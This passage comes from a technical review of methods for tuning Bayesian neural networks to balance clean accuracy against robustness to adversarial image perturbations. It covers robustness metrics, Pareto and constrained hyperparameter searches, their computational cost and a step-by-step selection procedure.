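samples. The paper sets both t and γ to 0.075, so 292 samples give an estimate within 0.075 of the truth with 92.5% confidence. The program also updates a second bound after each sample and stops early if nearly all the networks are safe or nearly all unsafe, in which case about 180 samples are enough. Wicker and colleagues point out that such a guarantee can still fail by chance. Their own bounds hold with certainty, because they add up the posterior probability of whole boxes of weights in which every network is safe.

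The 92.5% guarantee covers only the error from sampling networks at random. For a small patch of a digit, the researchers could check each sampled network with an exact verifier. That was too slow for whole images, so they attacked each sampled network with FGSM or PGD instead. In those cases, the guarantee applies only to an upper estimate of robustness.

The paper defines "safe" in two ways, neither of which uses the true label. In the first, no perturbation may shift the predicted probabilities by more than a tolerance δ. In the second, no perturbation may change the class, which the network draws at random according to its predicted probabilities. A network that always gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% is perfectly safe by the first definition but not by the second, because two random draws of the class rarely agree. The researchers note this difference. But a network that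 predicts "3" for every image with complete certainty is perfectly safe by both definitions, so anyone tuning with this measure should also require the prediction to match the true label.

The paper proposes selecting models by plotting probabilistic robustness against accuracy. On MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout had robustness values close to 0 or 1 for most images, much as an ordinary network would, while the values for HMC were nearer the middle. Dropout did better against weak attacks and HMC against strong ones. On a traffic-sign task with two classes, HMC had the highest probabilistic robustness in every test, but in some cases lower accuracy than the other methods. The paper calls the measure an effective criterion for selecting models, which seems too strong to me, because it compares only three inference methods and doesn't test whether the selected network's mean prediction withstands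 attack. Probabilistic and decision robustness are most likely to disagree when values are near the middle, as with HMC, because some sampled networks are then safe and others are not.

Checking one image took 120 seconds on average, so the 50 images in the MNIST test take 100 minutes, and a search over 100 candidates would take a week. But a search needs only the average over images. If the program draws a new image with each new set of weights, the same formula applies to that average, and 292 checks are enough for the whole dataset, which takes two or three minutes at the paper's speed. An error of 0.075 is too large to distinguish similar candidates, but reducing it to 0.01 takes about 16,400 checks, or two to three hours per candidate.

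### The softmax difference

Carbone and colleagues compute the softmax difference from N test images x and their attacked versions x̃:

(1/N) · Σⱼ maxₖ | pₖ(xⱼ) − pₖ(x̃ⱼ) |

where pₖ is the mean predicted probability of class k. Each image contributes the largest change in any class's probability, and robustness is one minus the average. They chose it because it is smooth, which would also be convenient in a search. Accuracy on 500 images can change only in steps of 0.2 points, while the softmax difference responds to any change in the probabilities.

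This score doesn't measure whether the decision changes, so it favours unsure networks. If the top class leads the runner-up by m in probability, an attack must shift some class's probability by at least m/2 to change the decision. A network that is always unsure has small leads, so tiny shifts can change its decisions while still giving it a high score.

Suppose a network with two classes gives the true class a raw score 4 higher than the other, and so a probability of 0.98. An attack that reverses this lead lowers the probability to 0.02, so the softmax difference is 0.96 and the robustness is 0.04. If all the raw scores are divided by 100, the attack still changes the decision, but the probability falls only from 0.51 to 0.49 and the robustness is 0.98. A search could therefore raise this score with any setting that makes the network less confident, such as a very narrow prior or a high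 softmax temperature.

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, warned that softmax outputs are a poor guide to the strength of an adversarial example and that existing attacks can easily manipulate them, but researchers still used them. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats a softmax robustness above 0.5 on most images as evidence that Bayesian predictions are robust. A score above 0.5 rules out a changed decision only if the network was completely certain of the clean image, because m/2 reaches 0.5 only when m is 1.

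Carbone and colleagues compared more than 1,000 networks, but they used a different attack strength for HMC, variational inference and ordinary training, according to how robust each was on average. Even apart from the faults in their attack, their plots can therefore show a trend within one method but not which method is more robust.

### Log-likelihood under attack

The negative log-likelihood avoids some of these problems because it uses the true label. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that predicting probabilities higher or lower than the true ones cannot improve the score on average.

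*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* reports it for the MNIST defences, again with perturbations of total length up to 2 (lower is better):

| Defence | Clean | One attack step | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.12** | 6.95 | 16.33 |
| MIX, a mixture of attacks | 0.22 | **1.25** | **2.88** |
| One-step attacks, half clean | 0.37 | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Learned attacks, half clean | 0.38 | 1.91 | 4.64 |
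| onPure | 3.46 | 3.79 | 4.10 |
| offPure | 10.18 | 10.78 | 10.71 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 2.82 | 7.68 | 14.90 |

The choice between MIX and onPure depended on the robustness weight when they were compared by accuracy, because onPure was more accurate under PGD (0.81 against 0.70). MIX has the better log-likelihood both on clean images and under PGD, so it scores better on this measure at every weight. The difference in log-likelihood on clean images is far larger than the variation between the three test sets. The difference under PGD is less certain, at a little over two standard errors.

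Confident mistakes explain the disagreement. onPure misclassifies 11% of clean images. If its correct answers add almost nothing to its mean log loss of 3.46, its mistakes have an average loss of 3.46/0.11, or about 31, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁴ for the true label. MIX makes more mistakes under PGD, but by the same reasoning their average loss is only about 9.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 7 in 100,000.

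Such extreme confidence is easy to correct after training. Suppose we replace every predicted probability p with 0.9·p + 0.01. The ten probabilities still sum to one and their order stays the same, so no decision changes. The worst perturbation for each image stays the same too, because the new loss rises whenever the old one does. But no mistake can now cost more than −ln 0.01, or 4.6. If both networks are nearly certain of every answer, right or wrong, the scores become:

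| Defence | Clean, corrected | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MIX | 0.23 | 1.45 |
| onPure | 0.59 | 0.95 |

After the correction, onPure is better under attack, and the choice between the two depends on the weight again. The threshold is 0.42, the same as for accuracy, because each mistake now lowers the score by about the same amount, so the score in effect counts mistakes. The original ranking therefore mostly reflected overconfidence that a user could have removed with one line of code. A search that uses log-likelihood should apply this kind of correction to every candidate, fitting its strength on validation images, before comparing them.

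Without the correction, the search has the same risk as with very narrow priors. A useless network that always gives ten classes equal probability scores 2.30, and every score in the PGD column of the first table is higher. A search that minimised only the attacked negative log-likelihood would therefore rank that network above all seven in the table. Adding the clean score can prevent this. With weight w on the attacked score and 1 − w on the clean one, MIX beats the useless network as long as w is below 0.78.

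Log-likelihood has the advantage of also working for regression, where there is no accuracy to measure. There too, it can give a different ranking from a measure based only on the predicted value. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, onPure had a smaller typical error than MIX under PGD+ (3.17 against 4.69) but a worse negative log-likelihood (7.97 against 6.78).

### Letting the network decline to answer

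Selective prediction accepts a network's prediction only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and passes the other inputs to a person or a fallback system. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. An attacker therefore has to produce mistakes with entropy below the threshold.

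Feng and colleagues summarise the results by average selective accuracy. Random rejection scores 50%, and the worst possible rejection scores about 12.5%. The corresponding best score is 87.5%, for a network that gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong. Ideal rejection removes all the attacked images first, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% by the time half the images are gone. If accuracy rose in a straight line, it would average 75% over the first half and 100% over the second, giving the 87.5%.

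The line is in fact curved, because ideal rejection gives an accuracy of 0.5/(1 − r) at a rejection rate r. The exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%. A score of 15% is therefore the worst case, although it looks slightly better than that if we treat the line as straight.

The CIFAR-10 experiments had two tasks. In the first, the attacker altered half of the images. In the second, half of the images were house numbers from SVHN, for which any answer the network gives is wrong. The attacker altered only these, to make the network more certain about them.

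| Method | Attacked images: FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | House numbers: no attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 73.0% | 15.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

With no attack, the networks are good at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar, but under PGD they reject practically every genuine CIFAR-10 image before the first house number. In the first task, ordinary PGD defeats the uncertainty scores even though it targets only the label. Raising the loss pushes the probability of the true class towards zero, and one wrong class often receives nearly all the probability, so the attacked image has lower entropy than a clean one. The second stage of PGD+, which lowers the entropy directly,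 adds little on CIFAR-10 because the entropy is already low.

HMC on MNIST was the exception, scoring 63.2% under PGD, which is better than random rejection. Its score fell to 47.2% when the attacker altered images of clothing instead. Feng and colleagues also tried rejecting by epistemic uncertainty, the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between sampled networks, and found no advantage over total entropy.

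An advantage of average selective accuracy as a tuning score is that a network that has learned nothing scores about 10%. But the score fixes choices that the user should make. It assumes that attackers alter half of all inputs, and it gives a 99% rejection rate the same weight as a 5% rate, though few systems could reject 99% of their inputs. As with accuracy, FGSM is too weak an attack to base the score on.

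*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* fixes the rejection rate at one half and tests on a mix of digits and pictures of clothing. The attacker makes the network less accurate and less certain on the digits, and more certain on the clothing. MIX had higher selective accuracy than onPure at every attack strength, so selective accuracy agrees with the uncorrected log-likelihood, and not with accuracy under PGD, about which of the two is better. One likely reason is that onPure averages its predictions over training digits, so it can confidently classify even a picture of a shoe as a digit. The correction to the probabilities described above wouldn't help, because it preserves the order of the classes and doesn't make a shoe look any less like a digit.

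### Risk and coverage

Sournac and colleagues studied selective prediction in networks trained on attacked images. Their networks have fixed weights and express uncertainty in a single pass. For each class c, an evidential network outputs an amount of evidence e_c of at least zero, and the predicted probability is

p_c = (e_c + 1) / Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

With ten classes, each class gets a probability of 10% when there is no evidence, and "cat" gets 91% when it has 90 units of evidence and the other classes have none. Evidential adversarial training adds a penalty, with weight β, on the difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. The penalty compares the logarithms of e_c + 1, where e_c is the evidence for class c, so it covers changes in the total evidence as well as in the predicted class.

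Their measures apply equally well to Bayesian networks. Coverage is the share of inputs that the network answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage. They prefer a variant, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages the share of all inputs that are both answered and wrong.

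Suppose a network gets one of four images wrong. If it is most confident about that image, the risk is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as coverage rises, so the AURC is 0.52. The share of all four images that it answers wrongly stays at 1/4, so the AUGRC is 0.25. If the network is least confident about that image, both measures are 0.06. Making the mistake with the most confidence rather than the least therefore raises AURC about eightfold and AUGRC fourfold.

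On CIFAR-10, averaged over clean images and AutoAttack at 8/255 and over four ways of varying the training images, they found:

| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT, which penalises changes in the prediction | 69.90% | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP, which also perturbs the weights in training | 70.29% | 7.68 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.84% | 6.52 |

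Evidential training is best on both. Between the first two rows, accuracy favours IKL-AT and AUGRC favours ordinary adversarial training.

AUGRC is still partly a measure of accuracy. At an error rate e, a perfect ranking of the answers by uncertainty gives an AUGRC of e²/2, and a random ranking gives e/2. With the most basic variation of the training images, IKL-AT's uncertainty separated right from wrong answers less well under AutoAttack than that of ordinary adversarial training, but its higher accuracy still gave it a lower, and so better, AUGRC (11.3 against 12.3). Perfect rankings would have given 9.6 and 11.7. AUGRC is acceptable for tuning if the aim is the best overall system, but someone who wants to know which setting improves the uncertainty itself should subtract e²/2 first.

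Sournac and colleagues prefer AUGRC partly because rare confident mistakes affect it less. This may be a drawback under attack, since an attacker wants to cause confident mistakes. They also report the coverage a network can reach at 5% risk. Under AutoAttack, with one of the four ways of varying the training images, this was 0.26 for TRADES-AWP and 0.23 for IKL-AT, although IKL-AT was 3 points more accurate. Perfect rankings would have allowed 0.55 and 0.58, respectively. Coverage at a fixed risk is easier to set from a user's needs than an average over all thresholds, but it is noisier. On 1,000 validation images, a coverage of 0.26 at 5% risk depends on just 13 mistakes.

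The measures sometimes agree. When Sournac and colleagues varied β, accuracy and AUGRC under AutoAttack both improved up to a middle range and got worse beyond it, so tuning β for either would have given a similar value. But AutoAttack and PGD, which they used for the main evaluation, are designed to change the label, not to lower the uncertainty. A Bayesian network tuned for selective prediction should also be tested against an attack like PGD+, with enough steps in its first stage to match plain PGD.

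## Searching the settings with a limit or a Pareto front

The user can set a minimum for one of the two accuracies, or have the search return a range of networks to choose from, instead of combining the accuracies into one score. Nearly all the published work on both approaches uses ordinary neural networks. The methods also apply to Bayesian neural networks, but evaluation takes more computation because every prediction averages over many sampled sets of weights.

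### A floor under clean accuracy

Duesterwald and colleagues look for the highest robust accuracy within a budget for lost clean accuracy:

clean accuracy after robust training > clean accuracy after ordinary training − budget

Ordinary training on SVHN reached 99.3% clean accuracy, so limiting the drop to 14 points sets a minimum of 85.3%. With this minimum, the search chose the network with 85.6% clean and 38.3% robust accuracy instead of the one with 70.9% and 40.0%. On MNIST, limiting the drop to 1.6 points raised clean accuracy from 97.4% to 98.0% and lowered robust accuracy only from 93.4% to 92.7%.

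The MNIST network falls below its accuracy floor of 98.2% (99.8% minus 1.6 points). A possible reason is that the tuning used 12,000 validation images while the reported accuracies come from the test set, and a network can meet a limit on one set of images but narrowly miss it on another.

Duesterwald and colleagues compared three ways of proposing settings on a 30 × 30 grid of training radii and shares of attacked images. Grid search tries evenly spaced points, and random search picks them at random. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) uses the results so far to propose settings that resemble the best ones. TPE usually found better settings in fewer trials, although random search did better with very few trials. None of the three improved much after about 50 trials. A Bayesian neural network would probably need more trials, because its prior variance and KL weight also affect the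 result and interact with the other settings.

TPE searches for high robust accuracy without using the floor, and the program discards every network below the floor after the search ends. This is easy to program, but it can waste most of the trials on networks with too little clean accuracy. With very tight budgets, random search and TPE sometimes found no acceptable network, so Duesterwald and colleagues advise repeating the search several times.

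In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) add a training penalty that makes a network treat two images as similar when their pixels are similar. They have to choose the penalty's strength and a similarity threshold. They accept a pair of values if the network keeps at least 90% of the clean accuracy it would have without the penalty and its accuracy on distorted images increases.

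The user chooses the 90%, and how many extra errors it allows depends on the task. If ordinary training reaches 60% accuracy, the floor is 54%, and errors can rise from 40 to 46 per hundred images. On SVHN, where ordinary training reaches 99.3%, the floor is 89.4%, and errors can rise fifteenfold, from 0.7 to 10.6 per hundred. Limiting the number of errors directly is safer for easy tasks. The condition on robustness is also too weak to select a network. The undefended SVHN network had 0.4% accuracy under PGD, so a network with 0.5% would pass. The search still has to maximise robust accuracy among the networks that pass.

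A floor on clean accuracy can select networks that no weighted mean would. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that a weighted sum can't reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards. Suppose network F has 95% clean and 40% robust accuracy, G has 91% and 50%, and H has 85% and 66%. G beats F only if the robustness weight w is above 0.286, and it beats H only if w is below 0.273, so G never has the highest weighted mean. But a floor of 90% excludes H, and G is then selected because it is more robust than F. That is the right choice if a contract or safety rule requires 90% clean accuracy. If the user only wants the lowest expected loss, the floor is a mistake, because F or H always has a lower expected loss than G.

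### A floor that holds on new data

A network that barely meets the limit on validation images may well violate it in use. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by splitting the held-out data into validation and calibration sets. The search uses the validation set to find candidates. The method then uses the calibration set to test the hypothesis that a candidate violates the limit, and accepts the candidate only if the data make that hypothesis implausible.

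Suppose the accuracy floor is 90% and there are 1,000 calibration images. A network whose true accuracy is exactly 90% gets at least 916 right less than 5% of the time, so a candidate needs 91.6% to pass with 95% confidence. Testing ten candidates gives ten chances of a false pass. Dividing the 5% among the tests keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%, but raises the requirement to about 92.5%. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues avoid the higher requirement by testing the candidates in a fixed order, from the safest to the riskiest on the validation data, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. The user takes the most robust candidate that passed.

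The Bayesian optimisation in the title of Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues' paper is a search method unrelated to Bayesian neural networks. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next setting. They direct the search towards the part of the front near the limit, where candidates are both useful and likely to pass. They tried the procedure on trade-offs such as fairness and model compression, not on adversarial attacks. But the test needs only a list of right and wrong answers, so the test should work for a Bayesian neural network with a fixed list of sampled weights.

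### Searching for the whole front

Often nobody can name a sensible floor before seeing what is attainable. Karl and colleagues then recommend approximating the Pareto front and letting someone who knows the application choose from it. Random search can do this without any changes. We train networks at random settings, measure both accuracies and discard every network that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) applies this filter to the clean and attacked losses of ordinary networks, and finds that it seems to help mostly by excluding poor candidates. The front contains only the best of the candidates tried, so better settings may exist.

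The non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm (NSGA-II) uses earlier results to choose new settings:

1. Train networks at a first population of random settings, say 20, and measure both accuracies of each.
2. Put the networks that no other network dominates in the first front. Set them aside, put the undominated networks among the rest in the second front, and continue until every network has a front.
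3. Within each front, rank the networks with the highest clean and the highest robust accuracy first. Rank the others by crowding distance, which is the gap between a network's two neighbours on the front, added up over both accuracies. A larger gap is better.
4. Select parents, favouring high ranks. Make new settings by crossover, which might take the training radius from one parent and the prior variance from the other, and by mutation, which changes a value at random.
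5. Train and measure the new networks, rank them together with the old ones and keep the best 20.
6. Return to step 4 until the budget runs out.

Crowding distance keeps the population spread out. For example, a front might contain four networks with clean and robust accuracies of (0.95, 0.40), (0.93, 0.50), (0.92, 0.52) and (0.85, 0.60). The neighbours of (0.93, 0.50) differ by 0.03 in clean accuracy and 0.12 in robust accuracy, so its crowding distance is 0.15. The neighbours of (0.92, 0.52) differ by 0.08 and 0.10, so its crowding distance is 0.18. If the search can keep only three networks, it removes (0.93, 0.50) because its crowding distance is smaller.

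Zimmer and Karame used NSGA-II in their November 2025 study of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. A population of 20 over 5 generations gave 100 configurations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and momentum, which is the share of the previous training step that carries over into the next. One objective was clean accuracy. The other was the lower of two robust accuracies, one under a transfer attack and one under a query attack, both at 8/255 on 1,000 test images. From the front they took the most robust configuration that lost no more than 5% of clean accuracy, so they combined a front with a floor. For a single network, the results were:

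| Training | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the settings in their earlier experiments | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| Configuration chosen from the front | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

The search lowered clean accuracy by the full amount allowed but barely improved robustness to the query attack. Adversarial training made the network much more robust to both attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by one more point and took much more computation. The choice of settings limited the search, because none of the four put attacked images into training.

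### Hypervolume

To compare two searches, or to decide when to stop one, we need a measure of a whole front, usually hypervolume. For two accuracies, hypervolume is the area of the region between the front and a reference point. This region contains every pair of accuracies that at least one network matches or beats.

Two defences, MIX and onPure, are on the front in the MNIST comparison under PGD. MIX has an accuracy of 0.97 and a robust accuracy of 0.70, and onPure has 0.89 and 0.81. With the reference point at zero, MIX covers a rectangle with an area of 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.679. onPure adds the strip between robust accuracies of 0.70 and 0.81, which is 0.89 wide and has an area of 0.098. The hypervolume is the sum of these areas, 0.777. Adding a network that either defence dominates would not change the hypervolume.

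Hypervolume is a poor way to choose between individual networks. When the reference point is zero, the hypervolume of one network is C·A, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. The ranking also changes with the reference point. onPure scores 0.721 and MIX 0.679 from zero, but from (0.85, 0.60) onPure scores 0.0084 and MIX 0.0120. The reference point therefore needs to be fixed before searches are compared.

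### Changing the settings during training

NSGA-II normally trains every network from scratch. In *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023) change the settings while the networks train. Their program trains 32 ordinary networks side by side and pauses every two epochs (passes through the training data) to measure both objectives on validation images. It sorts the networks into fronts as NSGA-II does. Within a front, it repeatedly picks the network farthest from those it has already ranked, so the top of the list covers the whole front.

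The program then overwrites each of the bottom eight networks with a copy of a random network from the top eight, including its weights. It usually moves each copied setting by up to three steps on a grid of allowed values, but occasionally draws a new value instead. Training continues until epoch 100.

In the robustness experiments, the search covered four settings for altering training images and the coefficient of the TRADES loss, which adds a penalty to the clean loss when predictions change under attack. The search reached a hypervolume of 0.354 on CIFAR-10 and 0.187 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.338 and 0.179 for random search. The standard deviations over five runs were at most 0.003, so the improvement is small but larger than the variation between runs. Tuning for clean accuracy alone was much worse, with a hypervolume of 0.245 on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 0.350 when tuning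 for both accuracy and robustness. One run took less than 25 hours on three GPUs.

This method needs some changes for a Bayesian network. With variational inference, the program can copy the centre and width of every weight's distribution. But if it also changes the prior variance, the copied distribution still fits the old prior, so holding the settings fixed for the last part of training would be sensible. With HMC, the sampler has to run for some time from the copied weights before its samples represent the new posterior. The method can't search over the network's width or depth, because copying weights requires identical architectures.

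A Pareto front can also include useless networks. In a fairness experiment, Dushatskiy and colleagues found many networks that gave every input the same answer, which counts as perfectly fair. The same can happen with robustness, because a network with 99.3% clean and 0.6% robust accuracy doesn't dominate one that always gives the same label and gets 10% on both. Dushatskiy and colleagues tried ranking every network below a minimum accuracy behind every network above it. This reduced the number of useless networks, though the hypervolume hardly improved. The same rule could enforce a minimum clean accuracy during the search, whereas Duesterwald and colleagues apply one only afterwards.

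### Setting the balance after training

Some networks let the user shift the balance between accuracy and robustness after training, without training a separate network for each balance. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier method of this kind, once-for-all adversarial training (OAT), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off*. OAT adds small modules that rescale the network's internal features according to a control value that the user can change. Training covers several values, each with a different weight on attacked images.

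OAT has hyperparameters of its own. In tests by Kundu and colleagues, the choice of control values in training changed clean accuracy by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22. Their alternative, FLOAT, needs only two values in training. It adds random noise to the weights θ of each layer:

weights in use = θ + s · a · η

Here η is noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, a is a scale that the network learns, and s is the control. Half of each training batch is clean, with s = 0, and the other half is attacked, with s = 1. After training, the user can choose any s between 0 and 1. A higher s raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Compared with OAT, FLOAT improved clean accuracy by up to about 6% and robust accuracy by up to about 10%.

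FLOAT resembles a Bayesian network because its weights are random, but it has no prior, and the noise doesn't represent uncertainty about the weights. In a Bayesian network with the robust likelihood, the clean weight λ helps define the posterior, so changing λ means running inference again. An adjustable version would need an approximate posterior for every λ, perhaps with centres and widths that depend on λ. It wouldn't have to be retrained for each λ, but evaluating each one would still require a separate attack.

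### What posterior samples add to the cost

Two works vary the settings of Bayesian networks on a large scale, but neither tunes the balance between accuracy and robustness. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* lists the possible combinations of settings for its plots of accuracy against robustness: 1,215 for HMC on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 250, 500 or 750 posterior samples, and 1,080 for variational inference. *URSABench* (Vadera, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides software that tunes a Bayesian network for one evaluation task of the user's choice. To tune the balance with it, the user would have to supply a score or a limit.

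As Vadera and colleagues point out, a prediction with S posterior samples costs S times as much as one with a single network. An attack multiplies this by the number of steps and images. For 40 steps on 1,000 images, each configuration takes:

| Network | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,000 |
| Bayesian, 10 samples per step | 400,000 |
| Bayesian, 250 samples per step | 10 million |
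| Bayesian, 750 samples per step | 30 million |

With 10 samples, a search over 100 configurations takes 40 million passes for the attacks alone, or 400,000 per configuration. Training may take even more. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps and one set of weights per step takes 11 passes per image, or 550,000 per epoch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so one evaluation takes fewer passes than one epoch. Population-based training evaluates every network every two epochs. Over 100 epochs, the evaluations would add 20 million passes per network to the 55 million for training, which is a good reason to use an attack with fewer passes for the intermediate rankings.

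Using fewer samples increases the random error in the mean prediction. This error is proportional to 1/√S, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Using too few samples at each attack step also weakens the attack and makes robust accuracy look too high, and adding more images doesn't correct this.

### Telling two settings apart

Suppose two networks have robust accuracies of 0.70 and 0.67, each measured on 1,000 images. The standard error of an accuracy A on n images is √(A(1 − A)/n), which is about 0.015 for both. If the two samples of images are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.021. The gap of 0.03 is only 1.4 standard errors, and would be two standard errors with about 1,900 images per network.

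Attacking both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the better network is right and the other wrong on 70 of the 1,000 images, and the reverse is true on 40. The images on which they agree don't affect the difference, so its standard error falls to about 0.010. The same gap of 0.03 is then nearly three standard errors.

Using more images doesn't remove the variation between random seeds, which Feng and colleagues saw at small radii. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two settings has a standard error of 2.8 points with one run per setting and 1.3 points with five. Duesterwald and colleagues averaged ten runs at each of 50 settings when they mapped how robustness varied, and Attias and colleagues averaged seven seeds. Few people have enough compute to do this for a Bayesian network throughout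 a search, so the repeated runs should be for the last few candidate settings.

Choosing the best of many noisy results also makes the winner look better than it is. If 100 configurations all have a true robust accuracy of 70%, and each is measured on 1,000 images with independent errors, the highest measured value will be about 73.6% on average. Pareto fronts have the same bias. When Dushatskiy and colleagues remeasured their CIFAR-10 front on test images, its hypervolume fell from 0.354 to 0.350, although the hypervolume of their CIFAR-100 front rose slightly. Karl and colleagues therefore insist on a test set that is not used for training or tuning.

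### Cheap screening and a strong final attack

Since every attack gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, a network that does badly under a weak attack is not robust. A weak attack can reject candidates, but it can't rank the ones that pass. Attias and colleagues suggest screening with Gaussian noise because, in their limited experiments, settings that helped against noise tended to help against other attacks too. But their penalty gave no protection against SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel or one frequency at a time, so screening with noise would have passed settings that fail against SimBA.

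Training can also take less compute during screening. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tunes a defence that randomly transforms each image, and saves time by using a subset of the data, fewer epochs and a weaker attack. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) uses quick training with FGSM as a guide to which settings will do well with training that takes more compute. Both papers tune ordinary networks, not Bayesian ones.

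The 2023 paper also describes successive halving, which trains many settings briefly and gives only the best ones more training. For example, we could train 64 settings for 3 epochs, the best 16 for 12 epochs and the best 4 for 48. Even if every round restarts training from scratch, this takes 576 epochs, compared with 3,072 for training all 64 settings in full. However, short runs may favour settings that learn quickly, such as high learning rates, and discard others that would have been better in the end.

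A strong attack at the end is essential. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tuned several ways of moving an ordinary network's decision boundary away from the training images of CIFAR-10. They compared accuracy under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, with accuracy under the full AutoAttack at 8/255. One of the methods was DyART, which concentrates on the images closest to the boundary:

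| Network | Clean | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler method, most robust under APGD | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| DyART, highest clean accuracy | 84.9% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| DyART, most robust under APGD | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

If a search measured robustness by APGD, its Pareto front would contain the simpler method's network and the DyART network with the highest clean accuracy. AutoAttack breaks both almost completely. The only robust network of the three isn't on the front, because the simpler method's network appears to beat it on both clean accuracy and accuracy under APGD. APGD's error also differs between the two DyART networks, so it can depend on the settings within a single method. Running AutoAttack only on the front is therefore unsafe, and it should also be run on candidates from other training methods and some from just behind the front.

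### The procedure

1. Fix the attack, the test radius and the rule for choosing, which can be a floor on clean accuracy or a choice from the front. Sign of failure: the floor moves after the results come in.
2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, with a calibration set as well if the floor needs a statistical guarantee. Sign of failure: someone looks at test results before making the final choice.
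3. Check the attack on networks from the extremes of the search range. Sign of failure: random noise or FGSM does more damage than PGD.
4. Train several seeds at two or three settings. Sign of failure: the seeds differ as much as the settings do. If every robust accuracy is close to zero, the test radius is too large for these networks or the training needs attacked images.
5. Screen many settings with short training runs and a cheap attack, and reject only the clear failures. Sign of failure: a few rejected settings do well when trained in full.
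6. Search the remaining range. Random search is enough for a handful of trials. With more, use TPE for a floor, or NSGA-II or population-based training for a front. Sign of failure: no network clears the floor, the best settings lie at the edge of the range, or the front contains networks that always give the same answer.
7. Retrain the finalists, including some from just behind the front, with several seeds, and attack them all on the same validation images. Sign of failure: the ranking changes from seed to seed. The data then don't support a choice between those settings.
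8. Attack the finalists with AutoAttack, and with PGD using more steps and more posterior samples. Sign of failure: one network loses far more robust accuracy than the others. Drop it, and if several do, repeat the search with a stronger attack.
9. Apply the rule from step 1, using the calibration data if there is a guarantee to meet. Sign of failure: no candidate passes, which means that the floor is too high for these methods or the calibration set is too small.
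10. Measure the chosen network once on the test set, and report both accuracies with the test radius, the number of posterior samples and the number of configurations tried. Sign of failure: either accuracy is more than two standard errors below its validation value.
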